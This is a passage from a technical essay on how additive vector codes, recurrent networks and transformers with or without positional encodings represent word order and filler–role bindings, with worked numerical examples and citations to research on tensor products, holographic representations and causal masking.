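The check digit on a payment card has a similar gap. Card issuers use the Luhn formula to catch typing errors. It doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number has a total divisible by 10. A plain sum of the digits would miss every swap, but the Luhn formula catches nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits, since 1 and 2 contribute 1 + 4 in one order and 2 + 2 in the other. It misses swaps of 0 and 9 because each contributes the same amount whether or not it is doubled (for 9, 18 − 9 = 9).

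Even if exchanging any two items changes a code's total, other rearrangements can still give the same total. Suppose cat, dog and bird have the one-dimensional codes 1, 2 and 3, and the three places in a list have weights 1, 2 and 3. Exchanging any two animals changes the total. But "cat, bird, dog" gives 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, and "dog, cat, bird", where all three animals have moved, gives 2 + 2 + 9 = 13.

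Linear independence rules out all such collisions. If no φ(f, r) is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of terms can produce a given total, and a linear readout can recover every filler–role pair. This takes at least as many dimensions as there are pairs. A code doesn't strictly need linear independence, because the totals only have to differ for structures that can occur.

### Order carried by weights

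The code 1 × cat + 2 × dog distinguishes the roles with fewer dimensions. If the agent has weight 1, the patient 2 and the verb 1, and the coordinates stand for cat, dog and chase, then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (2, 1, 1). Each term is φ(f, r) = w(r)v(f), the weight of the role times the vector of the filler. Exchanging fillers f and g between roles r and s changes the code by (w(r) − w(s))(v(f) − v(g)), which is zero only if the roles have the same weight or the fillers have the same vector.

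Each concept keeps one fixed direction, so this is still an additive code. It escapes the permutation argument because its coefficients depend on role.

Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, suggest using weights this way in vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long vectors and build structures from them by multiplying and adding. To store a list, they add one copy of the first item, two of the second, three of the third and so on. Their decoding method recovers the items and how many copies of each were added, even with some noise. It works for any total number of copies, as long as there aren't too many different items. However, they warn that many copies may interfere with simpler kinds of retrieval.

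Position weights are ambiguous because 2 × dog is also dog + dog. Deng and Raviv point out that the count need not stand for repetition, but a readout still has to interpret it correctly, and a list may itself contain repeats. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the strings "aab" (1a + 2a + 3b) and "bba" (1b + 2b + 3a) both give 3a + 3b. A plain sum would distinguish them, giving 2a + b for the first and a + 2b for the second. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 avoid the problem because every set of places has its own total, but these weights double with each place, so the twentieth would be 524,288.

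A coefficient usually stands for a feature's strength, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a concept's coefficient is its role's weight (1 for agents, 2 for patients) times its intensity. Then cat + 2 × dog could mean that a cat is chasing a dog, both at intensity 1, or that a dog at intensity 2 is chasing a cat at intensity ½. If intensities can take any positive value, a readout can't tell which is meant. If they always lie between 0.8 and 1.2, agents have coefficients from 0.8 to 1.2 and patients from 1.6 to 2.4, so a readout can tell the roles apart.

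Amplifying a feature in such a code could also change its role. An experimenter who doubled the cat in "cats chase dogs" to make it more prominent would get 2 × cat + 2 × dog, which has two patients and no agent.

### Networks that learn to use weights

Some small networks learn to store order in the size of each item's contribution. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The networks had to hold the whole sequence in a single vector before repeating it. To find out how, Csordás and colleagues edited the vector to replace one symbol with another and checked whether the network then produced the edited sequence.

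In networks with 64 units, the best edit subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, scaling both by a factor for the position. It worked 87 per cent of the time, while an edit that assumed separate directions for each position never worked. The separate-directions edit succeeded 91 per cent of the time in networks with 512 units and every time in networks with 1,024, so large networks seem to give each position its own directions. The scaled edit also worked roughly 95 per cent of the time in the large networks. Since it works in both small and large networks, its success is weaker evidence about how a network stores order than the other edit's failure in small ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks have too few dimensions for separate directions. By their count, giving every symbol its own direction in every position would take 300 directions in 64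 dimensions, whereas storing position as size needs only 30.

They call this an "onion" representation because the network reads it one symbol at a time, removing each to uncover the next. The symbol with the largest scale dominates the vector, so the network outputs it first. That output becomes the next input, which lets the network remove the symbol's contribution. Probes, including nonlinear ones, failed to read the whole sequence in one step, although the vector contained the information. If a symbol occurs twice, its vector enters the sum at two different scales, much as "a" would with weights 1 and 4.

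Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode every concept as a direction. But the onion is still a sum of scaled symbol vectors. In their fitted edits, the scales also vary from unit to unit, so a symbol's direction can shift somewhat with its position.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a recurrent network trained on English words. The network repeats each word one speech sound at a time, so it has to distinguish "gum" from "mug". A sound's vector was smaller the later the sound came in the word, as in the onion, but it also rotated, so that the same sound in two distant positions had nearly orthogonal vectors. Edits that replaced one sound in a real word to make a non-word worked 63 per cent of the time with scaling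 alone and 72 per cent with scaling and rotation. Most of the gain came from the fourth sound onward, where the vectors' sizes are too similar to mark position well.

Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients listening to short sentences. The change in the cortical response from one sound to the next also shrank over the course of a word, and this wasn't simply because later sounds are easier to predict. The recordings don't show whether the brain uses the size of these changes to keep track of order, and they contain too few repetitions of each sound to test for the rotation.

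## Additive codes that keep track of roles, and what they cost

Theorists have known for decades how to build sums that keep track of roles. Their constructions prove that such sums are possible, but not that any trained network uses them. The constructions also have drawbacks, such as extra dimensions, extra vectors to learn, or noise when a readout extracts the answer.

### Matrix binding

One method encodes the ordered pair (x, y) with two fixed matrices, A and B:

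r = Ax + By

Let x be the agent and y the patient. Exchanging them gives Ay + Bx, and the difference between the two codes is

(Ax + By) − (Ay + Bx) = (A − B)(x − y)

So the code separates (x, y) from (y, x) if (A − B)(x − y) is not zero, and only then.

Suppose cat = (1, 0, 0, 0) and dog = (0, 1, 0, 0). A leaves every vector as it is, and B swaps the first two entries with the last two. The pair (cat, dog) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1), while (dog, cat) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

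Even when A and B differ, exchanging the roles can leave the code unchanged. Suppose that cat = (1, 0, 1) and dog = (0, 1, 1), where the third entry stands for being an animal, and that B now doubles that entry. Both orders give (1, 1, 3), because the matrices differ only in how they treat the third entry, which is the same for cat and dog. If robot = (1, 1, 0), a cat chasing a robot and a robot chasing a cat still give different results. If A − B is invertible, exchanging any two different vectors changes the code.

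To make the items readable, Wattenberg and Viégas take A and B to be random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. If the original features v₁ to vₘ are nearly orthogonal, the transformed features Av₁ to Avₘ and Bv₁ to Bvₘ are nearly orthogonal too. The inner product of r with Avᵢ then gives the approximate strength of feature i in x, and the inner product with Bvᵢ gives its approximate strength in y. In the four-dimensional example, B times dog is (0, 0, 0, 1). Its inner product with (1, 0, 0, 1) is 1, so the dog is the patient.

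This depends on x and y being sums of a few features from a known list. The vector r has n entries, while x and y have 2n in total, so if x and y could be any vectors, infinitely many pairs would produce the same r. Even with a known list, reading the features from r is noisy. If x and y have ten active features each, r has twenty, and in 10,000 dimensions the typical error in reading one of them is about √(20/10,000), or 0.045. With fifty such vectors, each with its own matrix, the error would rise to about 0.22.

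Matrices can also represent nested structures without adding dimensions. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest encoding a node of a tree as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right children, and repeating this at every level. A node with vector c then contributes M₂M₁c if it is the left child of a right child, and M₁M₂c if it is the right child of a left child. These usually differ because the order of matrix multiplication matters.

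### Tensor products

Smolensky's tensor product gives a 2-by-2 matrix when the filler and role vectors both have two entries. Let cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Then cat ⊗ agent has a 1 in the cat row and the agent column, and zeros elsewhere. Without the verb, the two sentences have these matrices:

| | Cats chase dogs: agent | Cats chase dogs: patient | Dogs chase cats: agent | Dogs chase cats: patient |
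|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Extracting a filler in this way is called unbinding. To unbind the agent, we multiply the matrix by (1, 0), which picks out the agent column. This gives (1, 0), or cat, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or dog, for the second. If we multiply by (1, 1) instead, we add the two columns and get (1, 1), or cat + dog, for both sentences. A readout that sums over the roles therefore recovers exactly the role-independent code from the tensor product and loses the role assignment.

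The role vectors don't have to be orthogonal. Suppose agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0.6, 0.8). The matrix for "Cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for dog. Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is cat plus 0.6 times dog. Smolensky calls the extra part an intrusion, and for role vectors of equal length its size is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives (1, 0), with no intrusion, because that vector has an inner product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Smolensky proved that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. But they get longer as the role vectors become more alike, so they magnify any noise in the matrix.

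Role vectors can be linearly independent only if there are no more roles than dimensions. Beyond that limit, the code degrades gradually. Smolensky considered strings of any length, with a random role vector for each position, and calculated how many bindings would make the total size of the intrusions equal the size of the correct filler. That number grows with the square root of the role dimension and is about 40 for role vectors with 1,000 dimensions. He called the estimate very conservative because it adds the sizes of all the intrusions, though many would cancel in practice.

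Which structures the tensor product distinguishes also depends on the choice of roles. With only "agent", "verb" and "patient" as roles, it gives the same matrix to "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", just as Fodor and Pylyshyn's role-specific features did. In Smolensky's equivalent example for strings, with roles for first and second letter, a vector that contains both "ab" and "cd" also contains "ad" and "cb". No choice of vectors prevents this, because the sum for "ab" and "cd" has the same four terms as the sum for "ad" and "cb". This is the permutation argument with whole structures as the items.

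Smolensky's remedy is to use different roles, which can themselves be tensor products. A role such as "agent of loving" can be the product of a verb vector and an agent vector, so John contributes John ⊗ loves ⊗ agent. This separates the two sentences about loving and hating, but it doesn't separate "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary". We could separate those by adding a factor for the clause, but every factor multiplies the number of dimensions. Word vectors with 200 entries and role vectors with 20 give products with 4,000 entries. A factor that marks one of two clauses raises this to 8,000, while a 200-entry verb factor would raise it to 800,000.

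### Compressing the product

*Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) uses circular convolution to combine two vectors into one of the same length, so that a whole sentence can serve as a filler in a larger one. Circular convolution adds up the entries of the tensor product along its wrapped diagonals. For two-entry vectors, it adds the cat-agent entry to the dog-patient entry and the cat-patient entry to the dog-agent entry, so "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2).

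Those two sentences are still distinct, but compressing four numbers to two makes "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" both become (1, 1). With long random vectors, exact collisions like this are very unlikely, and the lost detail appears as noise instead.

Plate unbinds with circular correlation, which approximately reverses the convolution and returns a distorted copy of the filler, mixed with noise from the other terms. The system then needs a clean-up memory, a separate store of every vector it might have to produce, from which it takes the closest match. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) calls this step essential because the signal is so weak compared with the noise. Clean-up is also slower than binding, because convolving two vectors of length n takes time proportional to n log n, while comparing a noisy vector with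 n stored ones takes time proportional to n².

Plate's simulation used 512-entry vectors and encoded "Mark ate the fish" as a sum of three terms: the verb, Mark convolved with the eater's role, and the fish convolved with the role of the thing eaten. When he extracted the eater, the closest match was Mark with a similarity of 0.62, followed by John with 0.47 and Paul with 0.41. The other men scored well because Plate had built all the people from shared features. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had a similarity of only 0.33, about what their shared verb would produce on its own.

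The margins shrank in nested sentences. Plate used "Mark ate the fish" as the object in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", then extracted the eater directly from the larger sentence. Mark still scored highest, but the scores were close: 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. Cleaning up the inner sentence first gives a stronger result, but the memory must already contain that whole sentence.

The required length grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs stored. Plate's approximation is

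n = 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

where k is the number of pairs, m is the number of candidate vectors and q is the probability of at least one decoding error. With 50,000 candidates and a 1 per cent chance of error, three pairs need about 430 dimensions and ten pairs about 1,240. That is a lot of numbers for little information. By Plate's count, identifying three pairs from a stock of 1,024 items takes slightly less than 60 bits, and his 512-entry vectors could hold that many pairs comfortably.

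Circular convolution ignores order, since cat ⊛ dog equals dog ⊛ cat. It can show who chased whom only because each animal is convolved with a different role vector. In nested structures, the agent of an object has the same combined role as the object of an agent, so the two can be confused when a frame contains another of the same kind. Plate suggested making order matter by permuting the entries of the two vectors differently before convolving them. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) describes another version in which order matters, and reports no loss of capacity compared with a standard version that ignores order.

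Permutation also keeps track of roles in a family of binary codes associated with the computer scientist Pentti Kanerva. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one that binds x and y by permuting the bits of y and then taking the exclusive-or, which is 1 wherever two bits differ. Let x = 0001 and y = 0101, and let the permutation move every bit one place to the left and the first bit to the end. Then (x, y) gives 0001 ⊕ 1010 = 1011, while (y, x) gives 0101 ⊕ 0010 = 0111. Without the permutation, both would give 0100. Anyone who has the code and one item can recover the other exactly.

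Storing several pairs in one vector adds noise. A common method sets each bit to the value that most of the pairs have there. With three random pairs, a quarter of the bits in a recovered item will be wrong, or about 2,500 out of 10,000. That is still easy to clean up because an unrelated vector would differ in about 5,000 bits, give or take 50. With 21 pairs, about 4,120 bits are wrong, still far fewer than the 5,000 expected by chance. A 100-bit vector would not have this margin, and Wattenberg and Viégas note that the method needs extremely large vectors.

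These codes are closely related. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) mentions a general formula, called quadratic binding, that covers both the tensor product and circular convolution. McCoy and colleagues treat all the major codes of this kind as tensor products followed by a linear transformation. If so, as they acknowledge, showing that a network's vectors fit a transformed tensor product doesn't establish which of these codes the network uses.

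### One feature for each pair, or fewer

The most direct way to mark roles is to give every filler–role pair its own feature, with unrelated features for "cat as agent" and "cat as patient". If each feature has its own unit, this is what Smolensky calls the purely local case of the tensor product, in which every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1.

But a code can mark combinations without having a unit for each. O'Reilly and Busby illustrated this in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (2001) with scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. There are three colours and three shapes, so six units can show which features are present, but not which belong together. A seventh unit, active if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle, is enough to distinguish all 18 scenes. For example, it is active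 for a red circle with a green square and inactive for a red square with a green circle.

Seven units are therefore enough here, whereas having one for every coloured shape would take nine. The saving depends on there being only two objects. Three objects that use all three colours and all three shapes have six possible pairings. The extra unit is inactive for two of these and active for the other four, so it can't identify the pairing. More objects require more such units, each responding to a different mixture of combinations.

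O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about what was where in displays of two objects on a four-by-four grid. Some of its 200 hidden units came to respond to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to a location regardless of the object, or to an object's features regardless of location. After training on about a quarter of the displays, the network was right about 95 per cent of the time when familiar objects appeared in new places, and about 85 per cent of the time with two objects it had never seen. These results are better evidence that the units had captured something systematic than the fact O'Reilly and Busby stress, that 200 units covered more than 62,400 displays, since 200 on–off units have 2²⁰⁰ possible states. They did not think such units could solve the brain's binding problems alone, and expected selective attention to help.

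### The bill for 50,000 words in 20 roles

A vocabulary of 50,000 words in 20 roles has a million filler–role pairs. Giving them linearly independent vectors would take a million dimensions, so a network of realistic size will have some interference. Suppose the network has 4,000 dimensions and all its vectors are random and about one unit long, except that the tensor product uses 200-entry word vectors and 20 orthogonal role vectors. The drawbacks of each code are then roughly as follows.

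| Code | What the network has to learn | Numbers to learn | Typical false reading, 3 roles filled | Typical false reading, 20 roles filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per pair | 1,000,000 pair vectors | 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Matrix binding | 50,000 word vectors, 20 matrices | 520 million | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Circular convolution | 50,000 word vectors, 20 role vectors | 200 million | 0.03 | 0.07 |
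| Tensor product | 50,000 short word vectors, 20 short role vectors | 10 million | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A false reading is the inner product of the code with the vector for an absent pair, here a wrong word in a filled role. A pair that is present gives a reading of about 1. The largest of a million false readings would typically be only about five times the values in the table, so a threshold of one half would nearly always give the right answer.

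A million pair features would therefore fit into 4,000 dimensions with little interference, provided that few are active at once. With three roles filled, they interfere less than the tensor product does. The tensor product has only 200 dimensions for the words in each role, so "cat as agent" and "dog as agent" overlap more than two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions would. The disadvantage of separate features is that they require learning 400 times as many parameters as the tensor product.

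### Echo features

A researcher who didn't know about the matrices in matrix binding would probably see separate features for the same concept in different roles. Wattenberg and Viégas consider vectors of the form x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums of the same m features. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, would probably find 2m directions in these vectors, v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ. Each concept appears twice, once for each place in the pair, and they call these duplicates echo features. A code with 20 roles would produce 20 copies of each concept.

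Each direction in the catalogue would correctly correspond to a concept in a role, but the catalogue would not show that one matrix generates half of the entries from the other half. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for that matrix. They say that if a single linear transformation matched enough features with their apparent duplicates, it would be strong evidence for this explanation. The number of matches matters because in n dimensions some matrix will map any n linearly independent vectors exactly onto any n others. A perfect match between 1,000 features and 1,000 supposed echoes in 4,000 dimensions would therefore not be evidence for the explanation. The matrix has to match many more pairs than there are dimensions, or predict echoes that were not used to fit it.

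Echo features could also mislead someone trying to change a network's behaviour. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical case, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to the current one. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt might then detect toxic content along Av, the echo of the toxicity feature v, because the toxic word came just before. If the next layer relies mainly on v, subtracting Av would have little effect on the output. Researchers have reported several cases where the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for controlling it. Echo features are only one possible cause, since a probe can also pick up correlations that play no part in the behaviour.

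With product codes the catalogue could grow much faster. If x and y are each sums drawn from m features, their tensor product is a sum drawn from m² possible products, and compressing it still leaves m² potential directions. Many of these would be too rare for dictionary learning to find, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features "dark matter". In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is not. They also cite a language model in which researchers found one feature for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. A product code might produce this pattern, but so could separately learned features, and Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural.

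### Is "cat as agent" just another feature?

A defender of the additive hypothesis can accept all of these constructions and say that they support it. In each of the real-valued codes, the vector for a sentence is a sum with one term per filler–role pair. If we call each term a feature, the vector is a sum of features, and the formula doesn't require a feature to be as simple as "cat".

McCoy and colleagues concede this point but object to the number of separate concepts a language model would have to learn. Zhang and McCoy say the same about lists and sentences, and add that treating each pair as an indivisible concept doesn't capture how the concepts are related.

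The objection about the number of word-role pairs is much stronger as a point about learning than about storage, since a few thousand dimensions can hold a million nearly orthogonal directions. If a word occurs 200 times in the training data, spread evenly over 20 roles, a network that learned every pair independently would have ten examples of each, and nothing it learned about the word as a subject would help with the word as an object. Real words are spread far less evenly, so many pairs would have no examples at all. A network could have features only for the pairs in its training data, which would reduce the number of features, but it would then have no feature for a familiar word in a new role.

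The complaint about relations is about explanation. In a tensor product, the difference between "cat as agent" and "dog as agent" is (cat − dog) ⊗ agent, and their difference as patients is (cat − dog) ⊗ patient, so both contain the same factor, cat − dog. A list of a million independent features could happen to have this pattern, but nothing about the list would explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn made much the same complaint about systematicity.

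To let directions depend on role, the defender has to abandon the version of the hypothesis in which one direction stands for "cat" wherever the cat appears. The broader version is much harder to refute, because any code with one term per filler–role pair satisfies it. It would still fail for a code with terms that depend on several objects at once, such as the one Uselis and colleagues' best-fitting formula suggests.

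McCoy and colleagues allow that networks may have indivisible pair features in addition to systematic ones. Zhang and McCoy describe tensor products as including the linear representation hypothesis and adding structure to it, and they derive sparse autoencoders with one feature per pair from a tensor product code. On their account, a catalogue of pair features can be correct but incomplete.

A good fit to a tensor product can't settle the matter either, because a linearly transformed tensor product can imitate separate features. If the filler and role vectors are all one-hot, each product is also one-hot, and a linear transformation can map each of these products to any vector. McCoy and colleagues recognise that their method could arrive at this solution, so they also test it on filler–role pairs that they left out when fitting it.

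## Which network architectures are insensitive to order

Theorists designed the codes in the previous section by hand, whereas a trained network learns its own. Its architecture limits which codes it can learn, and some common architectures are as insensitive to order as a plain sum, whatever their weights. To identify them, we can check whether any choice of weights makes an architecture produce different vectors for "cat chase dog" and "dog chase cat". We omit word endings so that both inputs contain exactly the same words.

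### Networks that add up their inputs

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, designed a network for data with no natural order, such as the cloud of points from a 3D scanner. It applies the same function φ to every input, adds up the results, and applies a second function ρ to the total:

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

Since φ(x) depends only on x, the proof for role-independent features covers this network, however deep φ and ρ are. Conversely, Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the inputs come from a countable collection, such as the words of a language, every function of a set that does not depend on order can be written in this form.

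Their proof numbers the possible inputs and gives input c the code 4⁻ᶜ. If cat is 1, chase is 2 and dog is 3, their codes add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 21/64, and no other set of words has that total. The function ρ can then assign each total whatever value is needed. This code fails if inputs can repeat, because four copies of "chase" also add up to 1/4, the code for one "cat". In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) fix this by giving each input its own prime number and adding the logarithms. With cat = 2, chase = 3 and dog = 5, both sentences give log 30, and 30 has only one factorisation into primes. So even a one-dimensional sum can preserve the whole multiset and lose only the order.

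Wagstaff and colleagues mainly object that codes like these are of little use when the inputs are real numbers, such as coordinates, because the codes have to jump abruptly between neighbouring inputs, whereas a neural network computes a continuous function. They proved that with continuous φ and ρ, a sum needs at least M dimensions to represent every continuous order-insensitive function of up to M real numbers, and that M dimensions are enough. One suitable code consists of the sum of the numbers, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on up to the Mth power. For example, if two numbers sum to 5 and their squares sum to 13, the numbers must be 2 and 3, in either order.

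With fewer than M dimensions, the sum isn't enough to compute even the maximum. If a readout could find the largest number from the sum, for sets of every size up to M, then subtracting that number's contribution would leave the sum for the remaining numbers, and the same readout could find the next largest. Repeating this would recover all M numbers from the sum. That is impossible, because a continuous map from M freely varying numbers to fewer than M dimensions must give some different sets the same sum.

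Many functions need fewer dimensions than this. The mean needs only the total and the count. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median, extra dimensions stopped helping beyond a number that grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs but stayed below it. They think the networks learned to estimate the median for distributions like those in training instead of computing it. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) covers inputs that are themselves vectors. It proves that a number of dimensions proportional to the number of inputs times their length is enough if some continuous function gives each input in the multiset a different number.

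These limits concern how much of the multiset can be recovered from the sum. Adding dimensions can't recover the order, but changing the inputs can. If each input is a pair of a word and its position, the sentences become {(cat, 1), (chase, 2), (dog, 3)} and {(dog, 1), (chase, 2), (cat, 3)}. These are different sets, so by the same theorem some φ gives them different totals. For example, if φ maps (cat, 1) to log 2, (cat, 3) to log 3, (dog, 1) to log 5, (dog, 3) to log 7 and (chase, 2) to log 11, the totals are log 154 and log 165. As before, φ can't just add a position vector to a word vector.

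Zaheer and colleagues compare their theorem with the older Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which shows that any continuous function of M numbers, even one that depends on their order, can be computed from a sum with a separate weight for each place. They write the function as ρ(λ₁φ(x₁) + … + λₘφ(xₘ)), where the λs are the weights and the sum has 2M + 1 dimensions.

Ignoring order helps when order is irrelevant. Zaheer and colleagues trained several networks to add lists of up to ten digits, then tested them on lists of up to 100. Their network that ignores order remained far more accurate on the long lists than the recurrent networks did.

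### Linear recurrence

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a state vector h. In the linear version, the update is

hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ

where xₜ is the vector for word t, and W and U are fixed matrices. Starting from a state of zero, three words give

h₁ = Ux₁

h₂ = WUx₁ + Ux₂

h₃ = W²Ux₁ + WUx₂ + Ux₃

The final state is still a sum with one term per word, but the network has multiplied each word's vector by W once for every word that came after it. For three words, this is matrix binding with the matrices W²U, WU and U. If W halves every entry, U leaves vectors unchanged, and the coordinates stand for cat, dog and chase, then the final state is (¼, 1, ½) for "cat chase dog" and (1, ¼, ½) for "dog chase cat".

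Exchanging x and y in the last two places changes the final state by (W − I)U(x − y), up to sign, where I is the identity matrix. If this is zero for every pair of words, W leaves every difference U(x − y) unchanged no matter how many times the network multiplies by it, so no exchange anywhere in the sentence affects the final state. For any other W, exchanging some pair of words in the last two places changes the final state.

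A network that is sensitive to some exchanges of words may still be insensitive to the one we care about. Suppose cat, dog and chase are the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and W swaps the first two entries of a vector, so that W² = I. "Cat chase dog" gives W²cat + W chase + dog, which is (1, 1, 1), and so does "dog chase cat". The same network gives "cat dog chase" the vector (2, 0, 1) and "dog cat chase" the vector (0, 2, 1). It can detect a swap of adjacent words, but not of words two places apart.

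Some networks look recurrent but have W = I. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, gives the example of linear attention, which stores a text in a matrix S. For each word, the network computes two vectors, a value v and a key k, and adds their tensor product to the matrix:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

Linear attention resembles Smolensky's code, but v and k both come from the word itself, so neither stands for a role. The final matrix is a sum over words, so it doesn't depend on their order. Gated versions do depend on order because they shrink the old matrix before adding each new product, which makes W different from the identity.

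A nonlinear step can make order matter even with W = I. For example, a network might keep a running total that starts at 0 and replace any negative total with 0. The inputs +1 then −1 take the total to 1 and back to 0. In the reverse order, the total stays at 0 and then rises to 1.

### Self-attention without positions

Transformers don't need a running state. Their central operation is self-attention, which lets every token (a word or piece of a word) draw directly on the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

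oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), and the weights for each i add up to 1. (Transformers also rescale the inner product by a constant.)

The attention weights depend on the tokens but not on their positions. If "cat" moves from first place to third, its query and the keys it is compared with stay the same, so its output does too. This property, called permutation equivariance, means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way without changing them. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the next layer receives the same vectors in a different order, and the argument applies again. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) uses this induction to prove the result for any number of layers.

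If the network then averages its outputs, both sentences get the same vector, even though the outputs depend on context and "cat" may have quite a different vector near "dog" than near "mouse". Making a word's vector depend on its context is not enough to record who chased whom, because here the context is the same set of words in both sentences.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Perplexity was about 4 with position information and 147 without it. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

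### How a causal mask reveals order

The result changes for models that predict the next token, as most current language models do. These models use a causal mask, which restricts each token's attention to itself and the tokens before it. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* states its theorem for any transformer with no positional signal, but the proof works only if every token can attend to every other. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues with showing in 2019 that causal transformers are not equivariant.

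In the sentences "cat chase dog ." and "dog chase cat .", the full stop is a separate token. In the first layer, it has the same query in both sentences and attends to the same four tokens, so its output is the same. The outputs of the earlier tokens differ. For example, "chase" attends to itself and "cat" in the first sentence, and to itself and "dog" in the second. The second layer therefore receives different vectors for the two sentences, and the full stop attends to all of them.

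As a numerical example, suppose that every token attends equally to all the tokens it can reach, that the values are the word vectors, and that the full stop's vector is zero. We leave out the rest of the layer. The outputs below have coordinates for cat, dog and chase.

| Token | Cat chase dog . | Dog chase cat . |
|---|---|---|
| First noun, layer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Chase, layer 1 | (½, 0, ½) | (0, ½, ½) |
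| Second noun, layer 1 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Full stop, layer 1 | (¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Full stop, layer 2 | (25/48, 7/48, 13/48) | (7/48, 25/48, 13/48) |

The last row is a weighted sum of the word vectors, with weights of 25/48, 13/48 and 7/48 for the first, second and third words. Early words get more weight because more of the later tokens include them in their averages. In a text of n tokens, the word in place t gets the weight

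(1/n)(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

so the mask has produced a code that records order in the size of each word's coefficient.

The example needs the full stop because without it the final token would be "dog" in one sentence and "cat" in the other, and that alone would make the final vectors differ. The equals sign has the same role in arithmetic problems. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that if two questions are rearrangements of each other, a one-layer causal transformer without position information begins its answers to both with the same token. Such a transformer would therefore begin its answers to "12 + 34 =" and "21 + 43 =" with the same digit, although the sums are 46 and 64.

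Irie argues that such models become sensitive to every position once they have two layers, and reports that practitioners knew by 2019 that the models could do without position information. Two layers make it possible to distinguish the sentences but don't guarantee it. If every token in the first layer attended only to itself, the second layer would receive the same vectors for both sentences, and the full stop would again have the same output.

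The one-layer result also assumes exact arithmetic. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 10¹⁶ + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 10¹⁶, because rounding removes each 1, while 1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ + 2. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, prove that such rounding expands what attention without position information can compute in principle. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

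### What causal models learn without position information

Haviv and colleagues found that models with the mask predict ordinary text nearly as well without explicit position information as with it. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 13.10 without position information and 13.05 with a learned vector for each position. The best of the other methods they tried reached 12.51. In the model without position information, probes could not predict a token's position from the first layer, but by the middle layers they predicted it about as well as in the model with learned position vectors. The model without position information also relied on word order, since shuffling the words before a token raised the average loss in predicting that token from about 4 to about 11.

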